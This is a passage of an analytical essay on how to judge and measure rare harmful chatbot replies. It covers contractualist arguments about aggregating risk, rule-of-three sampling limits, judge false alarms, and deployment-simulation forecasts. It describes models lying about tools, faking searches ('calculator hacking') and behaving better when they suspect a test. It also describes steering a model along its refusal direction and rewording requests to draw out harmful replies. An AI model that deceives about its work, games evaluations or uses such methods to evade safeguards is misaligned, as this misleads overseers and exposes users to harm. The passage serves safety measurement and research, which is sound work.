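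His other example, which is closer to the developer's position, is about nuclear engineers who ignore every one-in-a-million chance. Each of the many components in a reactor has that chance of failing catastrophically on any given day. With many reactors, the world would run that risk a million times before long, and there would fairly soon be a catastrophe. Parfit concluded that we can usually ignore a very small chance, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a single accidental death, but not when it could affect a very large number of people or when we take it a very large number of times. The second exception applies to the developer of a popular chatbot, who takes this kind of chance trillions of times a year.

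Which row is morally relevant depends on who is deciding and what they are deciding. The company decides to release a model with certain settings, and nobody there considers individual queries before the software answers them. The release decision covers every query until the next update, so it should be judged by the third row. A user deciding whether to rely on the chatbot should look at the second row, or at a longer period. Over sixty years, the chance of at least one harmful output would be about 1 in 460. The first row is relevant to a user deciding whether to send one more query.

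A developer could treat each day of operation as a separate decision with a smaller risk, since it could withdraw the model at any time, but it would still expect 100 harmful outputs a day, or about one every 14 minutes. To get the risk per decision below one in a million, it would have to decide whether to withdraw the model more than a thousand times a second.

The total can also mislead. If a thousand companies with a million users each replaced the one large developer, each would expect only 36 or 37 harmful outputs a year, but users would be no safer. The large developer isn't worse merely because it is large, since it also helps more people. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons has argued that adding up many similar risks doesn't by itself make someone more culpable. But scale changes how much a precaution is worth. A fix that halves the rate would prevent about 18,000 harmful outputs a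 year at the large developer and 18 at a small one, and the engineering might cost much the same. A precaution that is too expensive for a small company could therefore be worth paying for at a large one with an identical model.

### Should we add up harms to different people?

Some philosophers would object to the third row because nobody suffers 36,500 harmful outputs. The most developed version of this objection comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can reject a principle only because of what it does to them as individuals, so they can't pool their complaints. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones is lying on the floor of a television transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks, and we can free him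 only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him, however many millions of viewers this upsets.

A developer could use this reasoning to tell each user that a year of useful help is worth a 1 in 27,000 chance of reading something vile during that year. If that is true for every user, the developer could argue, no one has grounds to complain. This is a much better defense than the de minimis principle because it weighs the risk instead of ignoring it.

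Contractualists disagree about whether it works. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) tests the question with an imaginary virus that will kill a million children unless we give them all the same vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the choice as follows:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, with one leg permanently paralyzed |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others |
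| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children whose names we know die |

Frick takes the ex ante view, which assesses people's complaints before anyone knows how things will turn out and discounts each possible harm by its improbability. Rüger illustrates this with one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, then vaccine 1 is worth 8 and vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann, or only about any other single child, would choose vaccine 2. Frick therefore prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1. But he prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3, because the thousand identified children would gain nothing from vaccine 3 and stand to lose their lives.

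On the ex post view, we assess complaints by the results we expect. Vaccine 2 will kill about a thousand children, and it is practically certain to kill at least one. That child, whoever it is, will lose far more than the use of a leg, so we should choose vaccine 1. Scanlon originally held this view but later moved to the ex ante view, crediting Frick.

Vaccine 2 seems the right choice to most people, which favors the developer. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that counts against the developer. A hundred laborers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out. The injury from the mine would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each laborer has a 1% chance of being injured, so on the ex ante view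 each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay inside. On the ex post view you must remove the mine, because one of them is going to be maimed and it shouldn't matter that you can't say which.

Scanlon worried that ex ante reasoning could justify picking a few people at random for painful medical experiments, since everyone could expect in advance to gain from such a rule. Frick replies that a rule has to be justifiable to the people it affects at every stage, including when someone straps down an unwilling subject. By the same reasoning, even if every user had good reason to accept the odds when they signed up, a chatbot developer whose software can detect that a conversation is going badly wrong can't use those odds to justify letting it continue.

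An even more awkward problem for the ex post view is that it seems to forbid almost everything. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that principles that refuse to add up harms would rule out all action if we applied them to ordinary risky conduct. Almost any airline, bridge or hospital will eventually cause someone's death, and that person's loss is greater than the inconvenience to any one passenger or patient of going without it. Suikkanen tries to soften the view by letting people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they lived under. Every child could then complain about both the paralysis under vaccine 1 and the certainty of it. With the right weights on these complaints, the view favors vaccine 2, but it isn't clear what would justify those weights other than getting that result.

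Ex post contractualists also need to explain how to handle cases where harm is likely but not certain. Steuwer, who doesn't share their view, suggests that they discount the complaint of whoever ends up worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed. If forty million people each face an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death, the aggregate risk, meaning the chance that at least one of them dies, is 63%, so the worst-off person's complaint has 63% of its full weight. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to multiply the harm by one user's risk or by the aggregate risk. With 36,500 harmful outputs expected, the chance that nobody is harmed is practically zero, so the complaint is not discounted.

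Frick himself accepts that individual odds don't settle everything. In another of his cases, we can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred future miners. Frick would rescue Jones, although this means about two more deaths later. With a thousand future miners the figure is about twenty, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too far if it still favors Jones, so at some point the number of deaths matters. The ex ante argument may well justify releasing a useful chatbot to people who benefit from it, but it doesn't show that the total number of people harmed is irrelevant.

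### Risk concentrated on a few users

The figure of 1 in 27,000 is an average, and the ex ante defense assumes that everyone's risk is roughly the same. Suppose all the harmful outputs go to one user in a thousand, perhaps people in a mental health crisis who have long, despairing conversations with the chatbot. Each of those million users would then have about a 3.6% chance of receiving at least one harmful output within a year, and everyone else would have none. The same words would also hurt them more, as the Reddys pointed out about Gemini's message. A developer can't justify a 3.6% risk to these users by citing the tiny average risk. It would have to show that the chatbot benefits these users enough to justify their own risk. That may be true, since some of them have nobody else to talk to, but it is much harder to show.

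The developer might reply that it doesn't know who these users are, so as far as it can tell, each user's risk really is 1 in 27,000. Rüger tests this reply with a case in which vaccine 3 will fail for a thousand particular children. We have tested everyone and know how many such children there are, but the computer has lost their names. Given what we know, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, as with vaccine 2. An ex ante contractualist who goes by what we know must therefore approve of a vaccine they would have condemned before the computer lost the names. Rüger finds this absurd, because the vaccine would fail the same thousand children either way.

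It would also give developers a bad incentive, since a company could make its risks more acceptable by not looking into them. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance excuses us only if finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably expect us to spend. A developer would often fail this test. Its software already processes every conversation and can detect many signs of a crisis, and OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show them.

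In one of Steuwer's cases, a dust cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but the person already exists and is certain to die, so Steuwer gives their complaint its full weight. If a giant roulette wheel picked the victim instead, nobody would be certain to die beforehand, and he would discount everyone's complaint to one in forty million. The random draw behind a chatbot's harmful reply resembles the wheel, while a user's illness resembles the predisposition. If we follow Steuwer, a user in crisis can object to a 3.6% risk whether or not the developer has noticed the crisis.

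Protecting the people at highest risk can conflict with preventing the most harm. Suppose that 26,500 harmful outputs a year go to ordinary users and 10,000 go to a group of one million vulnerable users. The developer can afford either a fix that halves the ordinary users' risk, preventing 13,250 harmful outputs, or one that removes the vulnerable users' risk, preventing 10,000. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, discusses such conflicts in public health and finds that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many cases but perhaps not all. Here it favors the vulnerable users, who each face a risk of 1 in 100, while ordinary users each face about 1 in 38,000. Counting injuries instead of outputs would probably favor them too, because a harmful reply is more likely to injure someone in crisis.

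### People who get no benefit

All of these users get something in return for the risk, but a model's output can also harm people who have never used it. For example, a chatbot might falsely describe a job applicant as a convicted fraudster when an employer asks about him.

We impose risks on outsiders all the time. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* puts the chance that making toast will kill a neighbor in a fire at around one in billions, and nobody thinks the neighbor has a right to stop us. The purpose of the act must matter as well as the odds, because we would condemn someone who played Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger with a billion-chamber gun, even though the risk would be just as low. It probably also matters that the neighbor makes toast too, so each of us accepts a tiny risk from the other. A chatbot has a useful purpose, like a toaster, but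 the man it defames may impose no similar risk on anybody.

In *Imposing Risks* (1986), Judith Thomson gives an example of such a risk leading to harm. She turns on her stove and, through a freak accident, causes her neighbor's death. Thomson held that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. Critics object that these claims are inconsistent, since she could have avoided causing the death only by leaving the stove off, which she had no duty to do. Even if they are right about the word "ought", we can still think that she owes the neighbor's family more than a stranger would.

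Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain this kind of debt. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path, and debris from a plane tears off his arm. Ten million people live as he does, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury. Ex ante contractualists can't say that air travel was in Jeb's interest, as they could say of vaccine 2. They can still permit air travel, because his complaint about a tiny risk is much weaker than a traveler's complaint about losing all air travel.

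The difficulty is how much to pay Jeb. Suppose $500,000 would make up for the injury. One scheme pays $500,000 to each person who is hit. Another pays everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and the victims nothing more. Both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so the ex ante view gives no reason to prefer the first, and if the advance payment rose to a dollar, the second would be better on that view. Endörfer calls this callous. Defenders could add a duty to help people in Jeb's position, but he thinks this leaves them with a dilemma. If the help is worth about $500,000, even an ex post contractualist could permit air travel, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If it covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be.

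The same arithmetic looks even worse when applied to defamation. If a chatbot's false statements did $50,000 of damage to each of a thousand people a year, then by that arithmetic the developer could compensate for the harm in advance by paying everyone in the world less than a cent. Nobody would think this was enough for a man who had lost his job because of a false statement, since he needs a correction and compensation for the job.

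The risk of defamation is also unlikely to be evenly spread. Most people's names never come up, but a model may confuse a journalist who reports on fraud trials with the people he writes about, and repeat the mistake to many users who ask about him. Once he complains, the developer knows that its model is harming him, and can no longer treat him as one of eight billion people who each face a tiny risk.

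## Measuring rates by sampling ordinary traffic

The third premise of the dilution argument, that nobody could have foreseen the harmful output, is nearly always true of any single reply. Nobody at Google could have predicted that Gemini would give Vidhay Reddy a hostile reply while he was doing his homework. But a developer may be able to forecast how often its model will give such replies without foreseeing any one of them, just as an insurer can forecast next year's house fires without knowing whose house will burn. The simplest way to estimate the rate is to collect a large number of replies, count the harmful ones and divide by the total.

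### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 replies and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Dividing gives a rate of zero, which is hard to believe of a system that rules out so few replies completely. It is more useful to ask how high the per-query probability p could be before a clean result became surprising. The chance that n independent replies are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit:

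(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, because if it were any higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of n trials would come out clean. The true rate may be far below this limit, so a critic can't treat the limit as an estimate.

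The last column of this table assumes 3 billion replies a day, ChatGPT's approximate volume in August 2025.

| Clean replies in the test | Highest rate the test leaves open | Harmful replies a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 9 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 900 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 |

Ruling out a rate of one in a billion therefore takes about three billion clean replies, or a full day of ChatGPT's traffic. If a model stays in service for three months, generating an extra day's worth of replies beforehand would add only about 1% to the computing it uses, although the developer would also have to pay for a judge to read them all. But a model with a true rate of exactly one in a billion would produce an average of three harmful replies in this test and fail it 95% of the time. A model would need a true rate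 of about one in 58 billion to have a 95% chance of passing.

The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) borrows the concept of an operational profile, the mix of inputs that users actually send, from software engineering. A failure rate holds only for a given profile. If a model fails only in conversations about suicide, and such conversations become twice as common after a celebrity's death, its probability of failure per query doubles even though the model has not changed. The paper also notes that it is reasonable to treat trials as independent when each task starts in a fresh session, but not in long conversations, where earlier text affects later replies. A tester can therefore learn much less from a million replies in ten thousand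 long conversations than from a million replies in separate ones.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The developer of an established chatbot can take realistic test inputs from people's conversations with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI. They pick a user's message at random from past ChatGPT traffic, delete everything after it and have the new model write the next reply. Another OpenAI model, the judge, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from unsafe help with self-harm to false claims of having finished a task. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same judge over real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

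The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four successive versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering. Each forecast required conversations with an earlier version, so they could make forecasts only for the last three. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

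Across the 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The method can therefore tell common misbehavior from rare misbehavior, but a forecaster who overestimated every rate tenfold would also have a perfect correlation. The typical size of the error is more informative, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7.

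Williams and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict if a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only some categories of forbidden content. In those categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No version of the model produced extremist content on those prompts, so the test showed no change, although the rate in real use rose or fell severalfold. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

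These six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the results were. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
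| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's best forecast was that lying about tools, which includes inventing their results, would become about three times as common. But the researchers' main hypothesis, that their forecasts would beat the simple assumption that nothing changes, failed. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), and it tended to do better only where rates had changed a lot. The first four rows matter most for harm to users, and in all four the old rate was closer to the truth than the forecast. The simulation did beat forecasts based on the difficult prompts. Its lead was clear on the registered figures (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected an error that had understated the rival forecasts' accuracy. The correction weakened the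 result to p = 0.047, and they don't present it as confirmation.

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. This behavior is also the best evidence that the method can discover new problems, because an automated audit found it when the researchers went back and simulated GPT-5.1, the release in which it first appeared. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. They suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live system's, which they have since fixed. Imitating tools realistically is a more basic difficulty. They estimate that with a perfect replica of the live system, their worst error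 would have been a factor of about 2.5. That would be accurate enough for most decisions about releasing a model, but they haven't yet shown that they can achieve it.

Simulation also seems harder for a model to recognize as a test than artificial tests are. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, which would make its measured rate too low. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled as tests 5.4% of the real ones, about the same share of the simulated ones, and nearly all of the traditional tests. This advantage may not last. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks by the company's own staff produced 34 flags for serious misbehavior from GPT-6 Astra and 73 from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared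 with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better when tasks where either model showed such awareness were excluded, though a model could also suspect a test without writing it down.

Outsiders can do a rougher version of this. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them, to forecast how often a model would misbehave. About 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. That is too crude to show whether a model has improved slightly, but it can distinguish a problem that affects one reply in a thousand from one that affects one in a million. The forecasts were much worse for misbehavior involving tools and long tasks, which are scarce in the old conversations. A small developer with no traffic of its own could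 still learn roughly how often its chatbot will give some kinds of bad reply.

### What a simulation of this size misses

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit found none. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%, but they chose the higher limit because a single strange reply is easy to overlook. They assumed that the audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times, and they accepted a 5% total risk of missing any of up to ten new behaviors, or 0.5% for each. A behavior must appear 20 times on average to have at least a 99.5% chance of appearing ten or more times, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%.

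A behavior just below that threshold would occur about 86,000 times a day at 3 billion replies a day, and about 143,000 times at the 5 billion that growth in users suggests for late 2026. These figures assume the same rate across all of ChatGPT, but the study covered only the reasoning models and left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and people who had opted out of sharing their data. The true number could be higher, because people may well use temporary chats for the subjects they most want to keep private.

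The threshold also depends on the assumption that the audit will detect a behavior that appears ten times. The evidence for this is the rediscovery of calculator hacking, which was fairly common. A subtler behavior could appear fifty times and still go undetected.

Developers can measure rarer misbehavior when they already know what to look for. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, but a failure at that rate would still occur 15,000 times a day at the 2025 volume. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Estimating rates that low requires methods that don't rely on the failure occurring by chance.

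### When the judge errs more often than the model

Collecting more replies would lower these limits only if the judge were accurate enough. Suppose that one reply in a million is harmful, and that the judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. In a sample of ten million replies, it will flag the 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate will be about 101 in a million, about 100 times the true rate, and only 1% of the flags will be correct. A filter with the same error rates would block about 100 harmless replies for each harmful one it caught.

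A larger sample doesn't help, because false alarms grow in proportion to correct detections. In the three-billion-reply test for a one-in-a-billion event, this judge would produce about 300,000 false alarms and three correct detections.

The developer could subtract the expected number of false alarms, but it would need to know the false-positive rate very precisely. Estimating a rate of one in 10,000 to within 1% takes about 10,000 false alarms, and therefore about 100 million replies already known to be harmless. Even then, the remaining uncertainty would be about one in a million, as large as the rate the developer is trying to measure.

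It is usually better for people to read every reply the judge flags, and one person can read a thousand in a few days. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies to people in serious distress agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. They disagreed about difficult conversations, and would presumably agree that Gemini's message to Reddy was harmful. For borderline replies, the measured rate depends on which clinician the developer asks.

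Someone who reads only the flagged replies also learns nothing about the harmful ones that the judge missed among the millions it passed. If a reader checked 10,000 of the passed replies and found nothing harmful, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 were harmful. In a sample of ten million replies, the judge could still have missed nearly 3,000 harmful ones. Setting the judge to flag more replies would catch more of these but raise more false alarms. In a footnote, OpenAI compares this tradeoff to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

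GPT-6 Astra's system card describes OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents, which grades misbehavior from 0 to 4 and reserves level 4 for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, level 4 has only gone off by mistake or in artificial tests. That is reassuring about the agents, provided the monitor would detect such a plan. It also means that every level 4 alarm in real use so far has been false, and a reviewer who has dismissed all of them may be slow to believe a true one.

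Judge error also limits what we can conclude from the deployment simulations. Williams and colleagues used the same judge for their forecasts and for the outcomes, so they forecast how often the judge would flag replies. If it consistently flagged dark fiction wrongly as encouragement of self-harm, it would do so before and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate. The judge flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 for self-harm, so its false-positive rate in that category can't be much above 4 in 100,000. But even a false-positive rate of 2 in 100,000 would mean that more than half of those flags were wrong.

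### Rates that OpenAI has published from live use

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If those shares still held with 1.2 billion weekly users, they would be about 840,000 and 1.8 million people a week, with some overlap. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

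Such figures measure how many users seem to be in trouble, though many people quote them as measures of harm done by the chatbot. Most of those users were probably in trouble before they opened the app. A perfectly safe model would have the same numbers, or higher ones if people in distress came to trust it.

OpenAI's announcement didn't give the rate of harmful replies, which is a separate quantity. OpenAI reported that an update had reduced undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, which could mean a fall from 10% to 3% or from 0.01% to 0.003%. It also reported that the new model's replies met the company's standards in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because they tended to produce bad replies, so the other 9% is not the failure rate for suicidal users.

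Williams and colleagues later supplied some of the missing figures, in the last column of the table above. In March 2026, 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies were ones the judge considered unsafe on self-harm, and 5.2 of every 100,000 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. If these rates applied to 3 billion replies a day, they would amount to about 111,000 and 156,000 replies a day, respectively. The true totals could be quite different, because of the judge's errors and because most ChatGPT conversations fell outside the study.

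A rate of unsafe replies that looks tiny across all traffic could be substantial for the people most likely to be hurt. In OpenAI's October figures, 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, showed explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If all 3.7 unsafe replies per 100,000 were answers to such messages, about one such message in 14 would get an unsafe reply. This can't be taken as an estimate, because the figures come from different months, models and definitions, and some of the unsafe replies may have gone to novelists or to people asking for someone else. A developer could measure the rate for people in crisis directly by sampling only conversations that show signs of crisis, which would also require far fewer replies.

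Even with this much data, it is hard to tell whether unsafe replies are becoming rarer. The rate of unsafe replies on self-harm was 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 3.7 for GPT-5.4. But the GPT-5.2 sample had about 200,000 conversations, so its rate is based on only about ten flagged replies. A true rate anywhere between about 2.4 and 9.2 per 100,000 could produce ten flags by chance, so the two models may be equally safe on self-harm.

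A developer with figures like these can't plausibly claim that it didn't foresee unsafe replies about self-harm, although it couldn't have known who would get them. It could more plausibly claim that it didn't foresee a message like Reddy's. The closest published category is harassment, at 63.4 per 100,000, but it covers abuse of any person or group and probably consists largely of insults that users asked the model to write. An unprompted attack on a student doing his homework must be far rarer, but the harassment figure can't be used to estimate how much rarer.

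## Estimating rare outputs for a fixed prompt

Google could learn more about the hostile message Gemini sent Vidhay Reddy by replaying that conversation than by sampling all users' traffic. If it kept a record of the conversation up to that message, it could repeatedly give the same text to the same version of the model and count the hostile replies. Their share would approach the prompt's elicitation probability. A share of one in a thousand would point to a fault that testers could have found, while one in a billion would make the message look much more like a fluke.

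Estimating an output's probability by running the prompt repeatedly becomes impractical as that probability falls. If it is one in a billion, Google would need about a hundred billion replies to estimate it with a typical error of 10%. Several research groups have published methods that need far fewer.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling draws replies from an altered model in which harmful replies are common, then corrects for the alteration. Pollsters do something similar. If farmers make up 1% of a country, a pollster might make them 20% of her sample to hear from enough of them, then count each farmer's answer at one-twentieth when she calculates national averages.

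Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives the reply y to the prompt, and Q(y) the probability that the altered model, known as the proposal, gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels the reply harmful and 0 if not. Then:

elicitation probability = sum of P(y) × h(y) over all replies

= sum of Q(y) × [P(y) ÷ Q(y)] × h(y) over all replies

The second line only multiplies and divides by Q(y), so the total stays the same, provided that the proposal has some chance of producing every harmful reply that the original can produce. But the second line is also an average over replies drawn from the proposal, so we can estimate it from k such replies:

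estimate = (1 ÷ k) × sum of w(y) × h(y) over the k replies, where w(y) = P(y) ÷ Q(y)

The weight w(y) corrects for the alteration. If the proposal makes a reply 10,000 times as likely, that reply counts 1/10,000 as much. Software can calculate the weight exactly by running the finished reply through both models and multiplying the token probabilities.

Suppose a hostile reply to some prompt has a true probability of 10⁻⁶ and the proposal raises it to 10%. The average weight on a hit, meaning a reply that the judge labels harmful, is then 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1, or 10⁻⁵. Out of 1,000 replies from the proposal, about 100 will be hits. Their weights add up to about 100 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻³, and dividing by 1,000 gives the true probability of 10⁻⁶. If the 1,000 replies came from the original model instead, there would be a 99.9% chance that none were hits.

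The accuracy depends on how common the hits are and on how much their weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for the variance that we can rearrange as:

(relative error)² = (1 ÷ k) × [(1 + v) ÷ r − 1]

Here r is the share of the proposal's replies that are hits, and v is the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the hits' weights to their mean. If all the hits in the example have the same weight, v is zero and the typical error is 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 110 million replies to match that error. If the weights vary so much that their standard deviation is three times their mean, v is 9 and the error rises to 31%, which is still good for a one-in-a-million event.

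Errors by the judge are as damaging here as in plain sampling. Harmless replies from this proposal have an average weight of about 1.1, so a single false alarm among the 1,000 replies would typically raise the estimate to about a thousand times the true figure. The false alarm would be easy to spot, however, because a reviewer could start with the flagged replies that have the largest weights.

### When the proposal misses a route

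The example assumed that the proposal makes every kind of harmful reply more common. Suppose instead that a reply to a despairing user can be harmful in two ways. It can be openly abusive, with probability 10⁻⁷, or it can gently agree that the user is a burden, with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, so the total is still 10⁻⁶. The developer builds a proposal by making the model ruder. The ruder model produces abusive replies 10% of the time but gently harmful ones only once in a million.

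In 1,000 replies, the developer will see about 100 abusive ones, each with a weight of about 10⁻⁶, and almost certainly no gentle ones. The estimate will be 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too low. The developer can't detect this error from the results, because there are plenty of hits, their weights agree, and the error formula, applied to those hits, gives less than 10%. Repeating the test with the same proposal will almost certainly give the same wrong answer.

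Angell and colleagues point out that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs is the true probability. That is correct even in this example, but a developer that does a single run will nearly always get the low number. About one run in a thousand will include a gently harmful reply, with a weight of 0.9, and the estimate for that run will jump to about 9 × 10⁻⁴, or 900 times the true figure. These rare overestimates exactly balance the usual underestimates.

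Estimates can't be negative and their average is the true probability, so at most one run in twenty can come out 20 or more times too high. No such rule limits how often an estimate comes out 20 times too low. A high estimate is therefore fairly good evidence that a risk is real, but a low estimate, which a developer relies on when it calls a risk negligible, is weak evidence that the risk is small.

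### Steering a model towards harm

The repeated sampling of 313 harmful requests by Angell and colleagues shows why anyone would want a shortcut. The full results for all five models, as the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply, were:

| Model | Greedy decoding | After 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
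| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 replies per request, and to more requests after that. But sampling 10,000 replies per request requires more than three million replies per model. Even then, by the rule of three, a request that drew no harmful reply could have an elicitation probability of up to about 3 in 10,000.

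The researchers build a proposal from the model they are testing. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through the model, record its internal activity just before it answers, and subtract one set's average from the other's. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks refusal. Partly removing that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. This technique, called activation steering, needs no retraining.

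A heavily steered model makes a poor proposal because it may favor harmful replies that the original would almost never write, which makes the weights vary widely. To bring the proposal closer to the original, the researchers average the two models' probabilities at each token, which ensures that the proposal can produce anything the original can. They can also let the steered model write only the first few tokens and have the original finish the reply. This presumably works because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

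That leaves three settings to choose: how hard to steer, how much to mix, and when to switch. The researchers draw replies to a tenth of the requests under randomly chosen settings and weight the harmful replies by how likely the original model was to write them. They then pick the settings that make those weighted replies most probable and use the resulting proposal for every request.

Their estimates from 1,000 replies per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and they reported an overall saving of 10 to 20 times. They could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

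The method also worked when users weren't asking for anything harmful, which is closer to Reddy's situation. The researchers tested Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B with 20 leading questions that might draw out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 that might draw out invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

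These checks don't cover very rare replies. The comparison left out every request that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 plain samples, so it confirms the method only for probabilities of about one in 10,000 and above. The paper also reports much lower estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹². At that rate, plain sampling would take 200 billion attempts on average to produce one harmful reply. The estimate may be right, but a proposal that missed the main route to harm might also produce an estimate this low.

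### The same request in other words

The lowest of these estimates come from a test of wording. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing the meaning or adding tricks. They estimated the probability of a harmful reply to each version. The table shows two of the requests, one for ways to demean people because of their gender and one for ways to spread xenophobia.

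| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
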